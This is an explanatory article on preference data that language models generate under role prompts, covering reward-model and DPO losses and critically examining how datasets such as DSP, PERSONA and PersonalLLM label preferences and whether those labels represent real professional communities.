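# Role-Prompted Preference Data: How Language Models Generate It and Whether It Represents the People It Stands For

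## Preference data and the reasons for generating it with a model

Role-prompted preference data is data for training language models, produced by a chat model that stands in for a group of people. For example, a developer who wants a model to suit family doctors needs to know which answers they prefer. Instead of asking doctors, the developer can instruct a chat model to act as one and treat what it writes or selects as the doctors' preference. The doctors are then the data's target community, the real people whose preferences it should represent. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an early dataset of this kind, the Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) dataset, using ChatGPT in place of practitioners from four fields.

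### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a query, two responses to it, and a label that marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. For example, a patient might ask, "I take lisinopril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back?" Response A uses three plain sentences to advise against regular use, suggest paracetamol and tell the patient to check with a pharmacist. Response B explains how ibuprofen can weaken the effect of blood-pressure drugs and strain the kidneys, and lists the blood tests a doctor might order. Both are defensible. Training on many pairs like this one pushes a model towards short practical advice if the labels favour A, or towards explanation if they favour B.

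Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative shown, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both responses are right or both are wrong. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the grade to a binary label before training, which removes the distinction between slight and strong preferences.

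The usual way to learn from such pairs is to train a reward model, which is a language model with an added output layer that turns a query and a response into a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the query, $y^+$ for the preferred response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ is then

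$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the ranking loss, which training makes as small as possible on average over the dataset, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the label favours A. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the probability of A under the formula is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising A's score and lowering B's. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

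When people disagree, the reward model fits the proportion of labels favouring each response. If 70% of the labels for this pair favour A and 30% favour B, the loss is smallest where $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.7, which is a gap of about 0.85. The formula does not depend on who supplied the labels.

Once trained, the reward model stands in for the people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

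### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, removes the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

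where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to the response $y$ after the query $x$. In plain words, the loss falls when training has raised the probability of the preferred response, relative to the frozen copy, by more than that of the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. At the outset the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one brings the loss down to about 0.63.

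The formula is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from the reference model, and solved it for the score that would make a given language model optimal. That score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio above plus a term that depends only on the query, which cancels when the loss subtracts one response's score from the other's. The loss constrains only the gap between the two scores, so, as Lambert notes, training can lower the probability of both responses as long as it lowers the rejected one further.

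Reward modelling and DPO take the same input. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) define it as a collection of triplets, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. They add that conventional DPO assumes that annotators share the same preferences, which can bias a model towards majority views and against minority ones. A developer who wants the preferences of a minority, such as the members of one profession, has to include them when collecting the data.

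### Why judgements from a profession are scarce

Almost anyone can supply general preferences, such as those for helpful and harmless answers. Cheng and colleagues contrast these with customised preferences, which have to come from a particular person or domain. In their example, someone who asks for the most valuable films at a film seminar may expect an analysis of acting and cinematography, while the same person at a business event may prefer to hear about commercial value. A general annotator's label doesn't show which answer that person would prefer in either setting.

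Published prices give some idea of the cost, although they are mostly for general annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference-data curation project, reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work per pair and an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert gives a higher price, on the order of a dollar per label and sometimes more than ten dollars. He also describes a data vendor contract of about $500,000 as small and expects buyers to discard much of the early batches.

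Specialists cost more. Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour and each pair takes five minutes. One label then costs $12.50, and labeling each of 10,000 pairs once takes 833 hours and costs $125,000, not including the cost of recruiting the doctors.

Cheaper labels from non-experts often do little to improve a reward model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with automatic metrics for grading generated text, observes that in many cases both already outperform non-expert raters, so only annotations of the highest quality improve them further. The paper also argues that a reward model should reflect the preferences of the downstream model's intended audience. Volume alone does not help either. In an experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small seed set brought almost no gain.

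*Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (Kumar, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes DiagnosticSLM, a three-billion-parameter model that Hitachi built to diagnose vehicle faults. The team first continued the pretraining of an open model on 206 million tokens of automotive text. It then fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 automotive instructions with answers, which GPT-4o generated, and 52,000 general ones. Even for a task as simple as sorting web pages into relevant and irrelevant, the team considered it too expensive to have experts annotate the whole collection. It settled for having a language model sort 20,000 pages and people spend two hours checking a subset.

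The team had no automotive preference data for the last stage, DPO, so it used UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set, and left an automotive one to future work. The DPO stage raised accuracy on 876 multiple-choice questions about vehicle repair from 44.41% to 45.32%, or eight more correct answers. Adding automotive examples to the general instructions in the previous fine-tuning stage had made a much larger difference, raising accuracy from 37.79% to 44.41%. Whether automotive preferences would bring a comparable gain remains untested, and multiple-choice accuracy does not measure which explanations technicians prefer. Lambert describes UltraFeedback as the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, in which a strong language model rated the outputs of other models. It contains no human judgements of the responses.

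### System prompts and personas

Role prompting could fill this gap at little cost. A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of text, with markers separating system, user and assistant messages. The system message, or system prompt, comes first and holds the developer's instructions, which the user normally does not see. Lambert gives the example of a system prompt that makes a chatbot answer every question in the style of a pirate. The model replies by continuing the sequence, so the system prompt affects the probability of every word of the reply.

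A role prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to answer or judge as a given kind of person. The description of that person is the persona, which can be a short phrase such as "an experienced family doctor" or a paragraph covering age, training and place of work. The prompt adds no new observations of doctors, so any resemblance between the output and real doctors' preferences comes from the model's earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

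### Three sources of a label

The label on the ibuprofen pair could come from a person who compares the two responses. For example, a family doctor might read both and pick A, perhaps because patients act on short advice. The label then records which of the two responses that doctor chose under the task's instructions.

A language model can also make the comparison. The developer shows this model, called the judge, both responses and asks which is better, with or without a role prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) cites the high cost of human annotation as one reason for this practice and traces it to 2022 work that trained a reward model on a model's labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The saving is large, since Lambert puts the cost of a model's label at less than one cent.

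The developer can also assign a label by construction, which depends on how the responses were produced and requires no comparison between them. The developer sends the patient's question to a generator, the language model that writes the responses, once with a role prompt for a family doctor and once with a role prompt for a film critic, then marks the "doctor's" response as preferred. If the doctor prompt produces the long explanation, B is marked as preferred, even if every practising doctor would have picked A.

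Labels by construction are common outside role prompting, and many of them rest on something a developer can check. In Lambert's mathematics example, a correct answer becomes the preferred response and an incorrect one the rejected response. He also describes requests with a constraint, such as a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The model writes one poem with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, and the first becomes the preferred response. Anyone can check that label by reading the poem. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, relied on a looser assumption, that a larger model writes better responses, when they took preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. With a role prompt, the assumption is that doctors would choose a response written in the manner of a doctor, which can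 only be confirmed by asking doctors.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the degree to which a label measures what its makers claim it does, which here is the target community's preference. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, as with a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high.

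Suppose a judge with a doctor's role prompt is given the ibuprofen pair 100 times and chooses B 98 times, while 35 out of 50 family doctors choose A. The judge is highly reliable, more so than the doctors, but its usual label misstates what most doctors prefer. Running it another thousand times would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's tendency. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, for this pair alone, training on the doctors' choices would lead to a score gap of 0.85 in favour of A, and training on the judge's would lead to a gap of 3.9 in favour of B.

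Lambert's similar rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has the reverse. Collecting more data averages out most of the noise but doesn't remove the bias. Labels by construction are the extreme case. The rule "the doctor prompt wins" returns the same label every time, so its consistency provides no information about doctors.

Human labels have this problem too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, says that its data reflected the preferences of the labelers OpenAI hired, the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions, and the customers whose prompts were used. It does not claim that any of these groups was the right source. A hired annotator's choice between two responses may be a valid record of what such annotators prefer but a poor record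 of what doctors prefer. With human labels, though, a person did read both responses, and the developer can find out who that was and whether they belong to the target community.

The central question about role-prompted data is whose preference a synthetic label records, which is much harder to establish than it is for a human label. When a model is prompted to answer as a doctor, its label may reflect what its training material contains about doctors, or the tastes of the people and models whose ratings shaped its usual style. The label also reflects the developer's idea of a doctor, as written into the role prompt. Any of these may match what doctors prefer, but how often they do has to be measured.

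## From role prompt to preference pair in the DSP dataset

Every label in the DSP dataset is determined by how the data was constructed. Cheng and colleagues, most of whom worked at Tencent AI Lab, studied how to fit a reward model to one group's preferences without losing the general ones. To avoid the cost of human annotation, they had ChatGPT act as a practitioner in each of four fields (Academy, Business, Entertainment, and Literature and Art) and treated each field as representing a particular group's tendencies.

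### Queries and responses

The queries come from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers that Stanford researchers generated with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues picked 13,000 instructions that don't need a separate input, such as a passage to summarise. They sent each one to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, once with each field's role prompt, which produced 52,000 new responses. They also kept the original Alpaca answer, labelled "Normal", so every query has five responses.

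The choice of queries limits what the data can show about a profession. Samples in the paper's appendix include requests to describe an armadillo in three sentences, write a headline for a scholarship programme and compare a cat to a computer. None of these concerns the work of a researcher or a manager. If researchers' preferences differ from other people's, the difference is more likely to appear in answers about study design or conflicting evidence than in answers to general requests like these.

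The Normal response comes from text-davinci-003 without a role prompt, while the other four come from gpt-3.5-turbo with role prompts. Pairing the Normal response with any of the others therefore compares two models as well as two ways of prompting.

### What the role prompts contain

Each of the four role prompts contains an occupation, an instruction telling the model to forget that it is an AI, a description of how the person speaks and behaves, and three sample sentences.

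| Field | Occupation | Speech and character | Sample sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | An experienced researcher | Rational, logical, rigorous | Three statements of research findings, on a prediction model, an algorithm and protein folding |
| Business | A professional corporate manager | Decisive and passionate; responsible, brave, good at coordinating teams | Three remarks, on communication, pride in work and delivering on time |
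| Entertainment | A humorous and witty talk show host | Funny, relaxed, lively; ridicules life | Three one-line jokes |
| Literature and Art | A poet with infectious charm | Literary and beautiful; observes closely, pursues beauty | Three poetic lines about art |

All four prompts include the sentence "Remember you are not an AI model anymore," which adds nothing about any of the professions. Cheng and colleagues don't explain it, but it was probably meant to suppress the disclaimers that often opened ChatGPT's answers in 2023.

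Very little in the prompts concerns expertise. "Experienced" and "professional" imply that the person has some, but not what the person knows. "Rigorously" could affect the substance of an answer, for instance by making the model qualify a claim, but it describes how the researcher speaks. The poet's close observation might also add detail to a description. The manager is good at coordinating teams, but that skill has no bearing on most of the queries. The rest is manner and temperament. None of the prompts specifies a discipline, an industry, a standard of evidence, a decision the person has to make or a mistake that someone in the field would notice.

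The sample sentences reinforce each role's style of writing. The researcher's sentences read like closing lines of abstracts, and two of them mention a proposed method or algorithm without describing it. None of the twelve sentences answers a user's query, so the model can learn a voice and some vocabulary from them, but not what a good answer contains.

A more basic difficulty is that the prompts describe how practitioners talk, while preferences concern what they want to read. In the film example, the person at the seminar asks the question and expects a certain kind of answer, but in the dataset the persona answers it. How people talk can match what they want to read, as when a researcher who writes carefully also values careful answers. But a talk show host who asks about climate change while preparing an interview may want plain facts, and a poet may not want to read about the economy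 in verse.

One could defend the Entertainment and Literature prompts by reading the fields as settings rather than professions, since the developer of a comedy chatbot wants jokes whoever the user is. The target community would then be the audience for entertainment, not the people who work in it, and the developer would need to ask that audience what it prefers. Cheng and colleagues call the fields application scenarios, but they also have ChatGPT act as practitioners whose responses represent a group's tendencies. They do not settle whether a reader of the Business answers should be a manager, an employee or a customer.

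### The labelling rule

Once the five responses existed, the labels required no further calls to a model. For each field, Cheng and colleagues marked the field's own response as preferred and each of the other four as rejected. If $y_d(x)$ is the response to query $x$ for field $d$, the preference pairs for that field are

$$D_d = \{(x,\; y^+ = y_d(x),\; y^- = y_k(x)) : k \neq d\}$$

where $k$ runs over the three other fields and Normal.

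The same two texts therefore have opposite labels in different sets. The researcher's description of the armadillo is ranked above the manager's in the Academy set, and the order is reversed in the Business set. Each query yields 16 labelled pairs across the four fields. Twelve come from the six comparisons between fields, each of which appears once in each direction. In the other four, a field's response is ranked above the Normal one.

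If a developer pooled all 16 pairs and ignored the field, the Bradley-Terry loss would be smallest when the four role-prompted responses had equal scores, because each beats and loses to the others equally often. The pooled data would show only a preference for role-prompted answers over Alpaca's. Each label applies only within its field, so Cheng and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each field. They also trained models on a fifth set, in which the Normal answer beats the others.

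A set for one field doesn't rank the losing responses either. The Academy set, for example, has no pair that compares the manager's answer with the talk show host's, so a developer can't learn from it which of the two a researcher would prefer.

### How many pairs there are

Four rejected responses for each of 13,000 queries give 52,000 pairs for one field and 208,000 for all four. Cheng and colleagues write that their procedure gives four pairs for each query and builds up a "52K comparison set", but it is unclear whether they mean one field or the whole dataset. It could also mean one pair per field for each query, with 13,000 pairs in each field and 52,000 overall. The figure is easy to confuse with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and the 52,000 responses that ChatGPT wrote.

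Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used DSP in *BAPO*, a paper on how much general knowledge a model loses when developers train it on a particular group's preferences. They describe the same 13,000 prompts with five responses each and adopt the larger reading, counting 52,000 pairs per dataset. They set aside 2,000 of these pairs for validation. The count agrees with the labelling rule, so 52,000 per field is the more plausible figure.

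Both totals overstate the amount of separate information. The 52,000 pairs for a field contain only 13,000 preferred responses, each used four times, so one poor answer from the persona makes four labels doubtful. Human annotators would normally judge each pair separately, but here every label follows from a single decision, applied to the whole dataset, to prefer the field's own response.

The published files don't contain any preference labels. According to the project's code repository page, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, each record holds a query and five responses, tagged academy, business, entertainment, literature or normal. To get preference pairs, a developer names a field and runs a conversion script, which combines the query with the responses and attaches scores. Entering "business" instead of "academy" changes which response is preferred, but the text stays the same.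 *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes DSP as the Alpaca instructions augmented with answers aimed at different domains.

Cheng and colleagues shuffled the data and kept 5% for testing, or about 650 queries and 2,600 pairs per field. The training and test files list whole queries with all their responses, so no query has pairs in both sets. The test labels come from the same rule as the training labels, not from practitioners' opinions, so a reward model's accuracy on them measures how well it recognises the output of a role prompt.

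### Length and readability

The four role prompts did change the writing. Cheng and colleagues report these averages per response:

| Measure | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature and Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 145.34 | 137.48 | 143.87 | 143.78 |
| Sentences | 6.20 | 5.99 | 7.04 | 6.43 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 63.5% | 64.9% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| Flesch reading ease | 51.34 | 53.13 | 64.72 | 60.81 |
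| Gunning fog index | 12.62 | 12.25 | 10.42 | 11.61 |
| Coleman-Liau index | 11.32 | 10.96 | 9.23 | 9.77 |

The average response lengths in the DSP fields are within eight words of each other, and Lee and colleagues also noticed that length is fairly consistent across fields. This is a strength of the dataset, because a reward model can't distinguish the fields by word count alone. However, the averages exclude the Normal responses, which appear in a quarter of each field's pairs.

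Readability varies more. The Flesch reading ease score is

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Long sentences and long words both lower the score, so a higher score means an easier text. The appendix of the DSP paper mistakenly describes higher scores as indicating more advanced reading. If that were correct, Entertainment would be the hardest field to read and Academy the easiest, but the appendix concludes the opposite. The two other indices, on which a higher value means a harder text, confirm that conclusion.

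Dividing the average word count by the average sentence count gives roughly 23.4 words per sentence for Academy and 20.4 for Entertainment. This three-word difference accounts for about 3 of the 13 points between their Flesch scores. The other 10 points reflect word choice, since the researcher persona's responses in Academy have about 12 more syllables per hundred words.

In Cheng and colleagues' figures, Business has a more varied vocabulary (64.9%) than Literature (63.6%), and Academy is practically level with Literature. This doesn't support their claim that Academy and Business have a less varied vocabulary than Entertainment and Literature, which they suggest is because technical writers repeat specialised terms.

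Cheng and colleagues then looked for words typical of each field. They joined all the responses for a field into one document and scored each word by TF-IDF, a measure that rises with the word's frequency in a document and falls with the number of documents that contain it. If a word occurs in all four documents, only its frequency separates the fields, so common words such as "use" and "time" would dominate. They therefore removed the 100 highest-scoring words overall before taking the top 100 for each field. They see the remaining words as a sketch of the human preferences of the four fields. But ChatGPT chose these words after reading prompts that had their own vocabulary. The Literature prompt, for example, uses the word "beauty" three times. The frequent words in its responses show how ChatGPT writes as a poet, which may not be what people in literature and art like to read.

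The readability scores have the same limit. A gap of 13 Flesch points is good evidence that the role prompts changed the style of the text as intended, but not that researchers prefer the harder text. Many readers of research complain about how hard it is to read.

### Describing the American economy

The appendix contains the five responses to the query "Describe the economic system of the United States." All five describe a mix of private enterprise and government involvement. The Normal answer is 67 words long and includes a line on regulation and another on public services.

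The Academy answer is 109 words long. It describes the system as primarily capitalist, then as a mixed economy driven mainly by the private sector, and adds that the country uses the US dollar and belongs to the World Trade Organization. It gives no figures, sources or definitions. Its sober tone matches the role prompt, but its content is what one would expect in a school textbook.

The Business answer has 126 words and much the same content. It describes the government as having a significant role in regulating the economy, and in the next sentence describes firms as operating without significant interference. It lists Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid as safety nets, and closes by calling the system dynamic and constantly evolving. It doesn't mention corporate tax, employment law or competition policy, which a manager might want to know about.

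The Entertainment and Literature answers are easier to recognise. The talk show host greets the audience as "folks" and ends by comparing the economy to a sandwich made of different ingredients. The poet opens with "Ah, a question of economics" and later describes Americans weathering storms. Apart from these flourishes, both give an ordinary explanation.

The poet's answer, at 211 words, also contains the most economics. It is the only one of the five to explain that supply and demand drive prices and production, and the only one to mention inequality and recessions. A researcher who cared about coverage might well choose it over the Academy answer despite its ornate style. Another might choose the Academy answer because it is half as long. The Academy set labels the Academy answer as preferred, although nobody compared the two.

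In this example, the labels could be right about the talk show host, since most researchers would plausibly prefer a response without the sandwich. The pairs between Academy and Business are doubtful because the texts differ little and the differences have no obvious connection to the professions.

### Ten words beginning with "I love"

The doubt is stronger with a query that leaves no room for expertise. The instruction is to come up with a ten-word sentence that begins with "I love". The five responses are:

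| Source | Response | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | I love the smell of freshly cut grass in the summertime. | 11 |
| Academy | I love spending time exploring new places with my friends. | 10 |
| Business | I love spending time with my family and close friends. | 10 |
| Entertainment | I love laughter, especially when it's at my own expense. | 10 |
| Literature and Art | I love the poetry of raindrops on my window pane. | 10 |

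The talk show host's sentence is about laughter and the poet's is about poetry, so a reader could match both to their prompts. The Academy and Business sentences could be swapped without a reader noticing, because neither suggests the researcher or manager it was written for. Yet the Academy set records a preference for travelling with friends over time with family, and the Business set records the reverse. These labels reflect only which call to ChatGPT happened to return which sentence, so they contain no information about either profession.

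Four of the pairs do have a defensible label, because the four role-prompted sentences follow the ten-word instruction and the Normal sentence, which has eleven words, does not. The rule's label is correct here for a reason unrelated to the fields, and a reward model could learn from such pairs a general preference for ten words when the user asks for ten.

Other samples follow the same pattern. Asked to complete an analogy about relationships, both the researcher and the manager compare a relationship to a plant that needs constant care to grow and thrive. Asked for two effects of climate change, both begin with melting glaciers, and the manager doesn't mention costs, insurance or supply chains. In the armadillo sample, the manager's answer is arguably the more scientific, since it mentions bony plates and a diet of insects, small animals and plants. The researcher's answer includes the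 remark that people often use the armadillo as an example of an animal with armour.

Cheng and colleagues present these samples as typical but don't report how often the answers for two fields are interchangeable, and a handful of examples can't establish that rate for 13,000 queries. The examples do show that the labelling rule can't detect such cases. It always marks one answer as preferred, whereas an annotator who saw the two "I love" sentences could mark a tie or skip the pair.

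### A simulation and its later uses

Cheng and colleagues call DSP a simulation dataset, and in their conclusion they describe the study as a prior simulation of customised alignment. They do not report asking any researchers, managers, entertainers or writers to choose between the responses. This omission matters less for their main purpose, comparing ways to train a reward model, than for anyone who uses the data to build a model for actual managers. A comparison of training methods needs preferences that differ between groups and that a model can learn, and an artificial rule can produce such preferences.

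Later papers have kept the simulated groups. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, reused the four role prompts almost word for word, without the sample sentences. Their method, OPAD, in effect strengthens the persona without any training. At each step of writing a response, it compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the role prompt, then shifts the probabilities further in the direction the prompt moved them.

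The test of OPAD on DSP used 400 sampled queries, with a language model judging pairs of responses. With Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, as the generator and Llama-3-70B as the judge, OPAD won 56.0% of comparisons against the same model with an ordinary role prompt, lost 7.5%, and tied the rest. When applied too strongly, OPAD lost 48.8% of comparisons and won 39.0%.

The judge's instructions were to select the response that better fits the role, such as an experienced researcher or a poet with infectious charm. They did not mention accuracy or helpfulness, although Zhu and colleagues included both in their instructions for judging general dialogue. A response with an error could therefore win by sounding more like a poet. The result is reasonable evidence that OPAD makes a model follow its role prompt more closely, but not evidence of what poets prefer, because the judge was told only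 to assess how well each response fit the role.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), which presents a method for learning a user's tastes from a small number of comparisons, replaces DSP's labelling rule. It takes 100 DSP questions, with three user descriptions for each, and has GPT-4o-mini choose the responses that a user with each description would prefer. This removes the most arbitrary labels, because a model now compares the two responses before one is labelled as preferred. The user whose tastes the method learns is still a language model with a description in its prompt.

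## Other ways to turn a persona into a preference label

In DSP, the developer introduces the preference by writing the role prompts, because the label depends only on which prompt produced which response. Other datasets introduce it through, for example, an instruction to revise an answer, a written description of what the reader wants, or a judge's choice between finished responses. The method determines what must be true for the label to be correct and who could check it.

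### Rewriting an answer for a persona

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built much fuller personas than the four in DSP. They started from individual records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, so that details such as age and income occur together as they do in real people. They added personality scores, values and mannerisms, and had GPT-4 remove inconsistent profiles and fill in details such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas.

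The questions come from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people from many countries. Castricato and colleagues kept 3,868 questions after dropping very short ones and those that GPT-4 classified as uncontroversial. The remaining questions are better suited to revealing differences between people than DSP's request to describe an armadillo.

To make each pair, GPT-4 first answers a question without a persona's profile. It then receives the profile and rewrites its answer to reflect that person's values. Castricato and colleagues assume that the persona always prefers the rewrite, so they label the rewrite as preferred and the first answer as rejected. The dataset has 200 pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total.

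One model writes both answers, and the second starts from the first, so the label doesn't reflect a difference between models. In DSP's pairs with the Normal response, the label mixes differences between models with differences between prompts. However, the rejected response is always the generic one, and no pair compares rewrites for two different personas. The labels therefore don't show whether a persona would prefer its own version to one written for someone with opposite views.

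Castricato and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. This check is circular because GPT-4 also wrote the rewrites. For example, GPT-4 might infer from the profile of a retired farmer who values tradition that the farmer wants religious references, add some to the answer, and then choose that answer when it plays the farmer. This would count as a success even if most retired farmers found the references patronising. The check can catch rewrites that don't fit GPT-4's own reading of the profile, which would be about 12,700 pairs if the 4% failure rate holds for the whole dataset, but it can't show that the reading was right.

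For the second check, they recruited 80 people online and showed each of them one of 20 personas. Four people imitated each persona on ten questions, and Castricato and colleagues compared the majority answer with the models' answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4's values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, although the paper also reports that Llama-3-70B and Mistral Large agreed with the recruits more than GPT-4 did. Ten questions give a coarse measurement. If chance agreement is 50% and each kappa covers one persona, eight matching answers give 0.6 and nine give 0.8, so the whole range is one answer wide.

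The larger problem is that the recruits, like GPT-4, read a profile and guessed what such a person would choose. Agreement between them shows that people and models interpret a written description similarly, but both could be wrong about retired farmers in the same way. Testing the labels would require retired farmers to answer for themselves. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may not perfectly mimic real human preferences and that the personas represent only the United States.

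### Stating the preference as an attribute

A developer can also leave out the person and write down what the person is supposed to want. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used three pairs of opposite preferences:

- **Expertise:** an answer that a primary-school pupil can easily understand, or one that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- **Informativeness:** a concise answer, or a very informative one.
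- **Style:** a friendly and humorous answer, or an unfriendly one.

A simulated user has one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations.

The training data covers one preference at a time. For each of 10,000 prompts, the open model Tulu-30B wrote two positive responses, both meant to satisfy the same preference, such as conciseness, and GPT-4 chose the one that met it better. Jang and colleagues added a neutral response and a negative one. By rule, they ranked a positive response above both, and the neutral response above the negative one. GPT-4 therefore judged only one of the four comparisons for each prompt.

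These labels are easier to defend than DSP's because anyone can see which of two answers is more concise. But the developer still has to decide whether doctors want concise or informative answers, a question only doctors can answer.

The wording of an attribute also matters. A PhD student may not want an answer that only a PhD student could understand. The paper includes sample answers from its trained models to whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The expert, informative and unfriendly version is full of terms from plant classification but wrongly concludes that the banana is a herbaceous perennial rather than a fruit. The plant is a herbaceous perennial, but the banana itself is a fruit.

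Jang and colleagues also hired 24 crowdworkers to compare the trained models, which gives some evidence on whether GPT-4 can replace people in judging such attributes. GPT-4 favoured their main method, which trains a model for each preference and averages the models' parameters, while the crowdworkers favoured an alternative that trains one model on all the combinations. When the two were compared directly, leaving out ties, GPT-4 chose the averaged model in 53% of 328 cases and the crowdworkers chose the alternative in 56% of 153. Both figures are close enough to 50% to be due to chance, so the apparent disagreement is weak evidence against GPT-4 as a judge.

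Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, replaced the fixed list of attributes with descriptions written for each query. They selected about 66,000 instructions from existing preference datasets, including DSP. For each instruction, GPT-4-Turbo generated three sets of values covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, turned each set into a system message, and wrote an answer to match. The resulting dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, contains 197,000 answers.

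To make a preference pair, Lee, Park and colleagues take one system message and mark the answer written for it as preferred. The rejected response is one of the two answers written for the other messages. DSP labels pairs the same way, but uses professions instead of descriptions of values, and in both cases nobody compares the answers. Unlike DSP, which needs a separate reward model for each field, Lee, Park and colleagues keep the system message in the training input, so one reward model can serve every description.

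The label is right if the preferred answer fits its system message better than the rejected answer does, which a reader can check without belonging to any profession. It can still be wrong when the system messages are compatible. In one example from the paper, the user wants a Python function that finds the longer of two strings, and the system message describes a programming mentor who offers several solutions and teaches by a code of ethics. Offering several solutions changes the answer, but the code of ethics has no obvious bearing on the task. If another message differed mainly on a point like that, both answers might fit equally well. Lee, Park and colleagues report that the sets of values for each instruction have low similarity, which makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

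They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Janus, on the collection. Human evaluators compared its answers with those of other models on new system messages, and Janus won or tied 75.2% of the time against Mistral 7B Instruct and 66.4% against GPT-4. The evaluators used scoring rubrics drafted with a language model's help, so the test measured how well an answer fit the stated values. This version of Janus learned only from the 197,000 answers, not from the preference pairs, so the result supports the quality of the answers but doesn't test the labels.

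### Judging in character

A judge with a role prompt compares the two responses in a pair, which labeling by construction does not do. The judge can choose the same response for different profiles, and the developer can let it declare a tie on pairs such as DSP's two "I love" sentences.

*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) still uses this approach. It gives language models reader profiles, has them choose between explanations of a fact-check, and uses their choices to train a model that rewrites explanations for different readers.

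One risk is that the profile hardly affects the judge's choice. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) took 500 personas from PersonaHub, a large persona database, and had a reward model score eight responses to each prompt on behalf of each persona. For close to 90% of the prompts, more than half of the personas had the same favourite response. If the profile has little effect, 500 sets of labels provide little more information than one set.

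This result has two limits. The judge was a reward model built to score responses in general, and a chat model might react more strongly to a profile. Also, 500 real people might agree on many of these responses too, so agreement between personas isn't necessarily an error. Zollo and colleagues had no human choices between the same responses to compare with, so their test measures how much the personas agreed but can't establish whether they agreed more than real people would.

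### Mixing reward models

Zollo and colleagues proposed a way of simulating users that needs no persona. Their dataset, also called PersonalLLM, has 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight responses each, all from strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ten existing reward models score every response, and each simulated user is a set of weights on those scores. For user $i$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

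$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, \text{RM}_b(x,y)$$

where $\text{RM}_b$ is the score from reward model $b$ and $w_b^i$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it.

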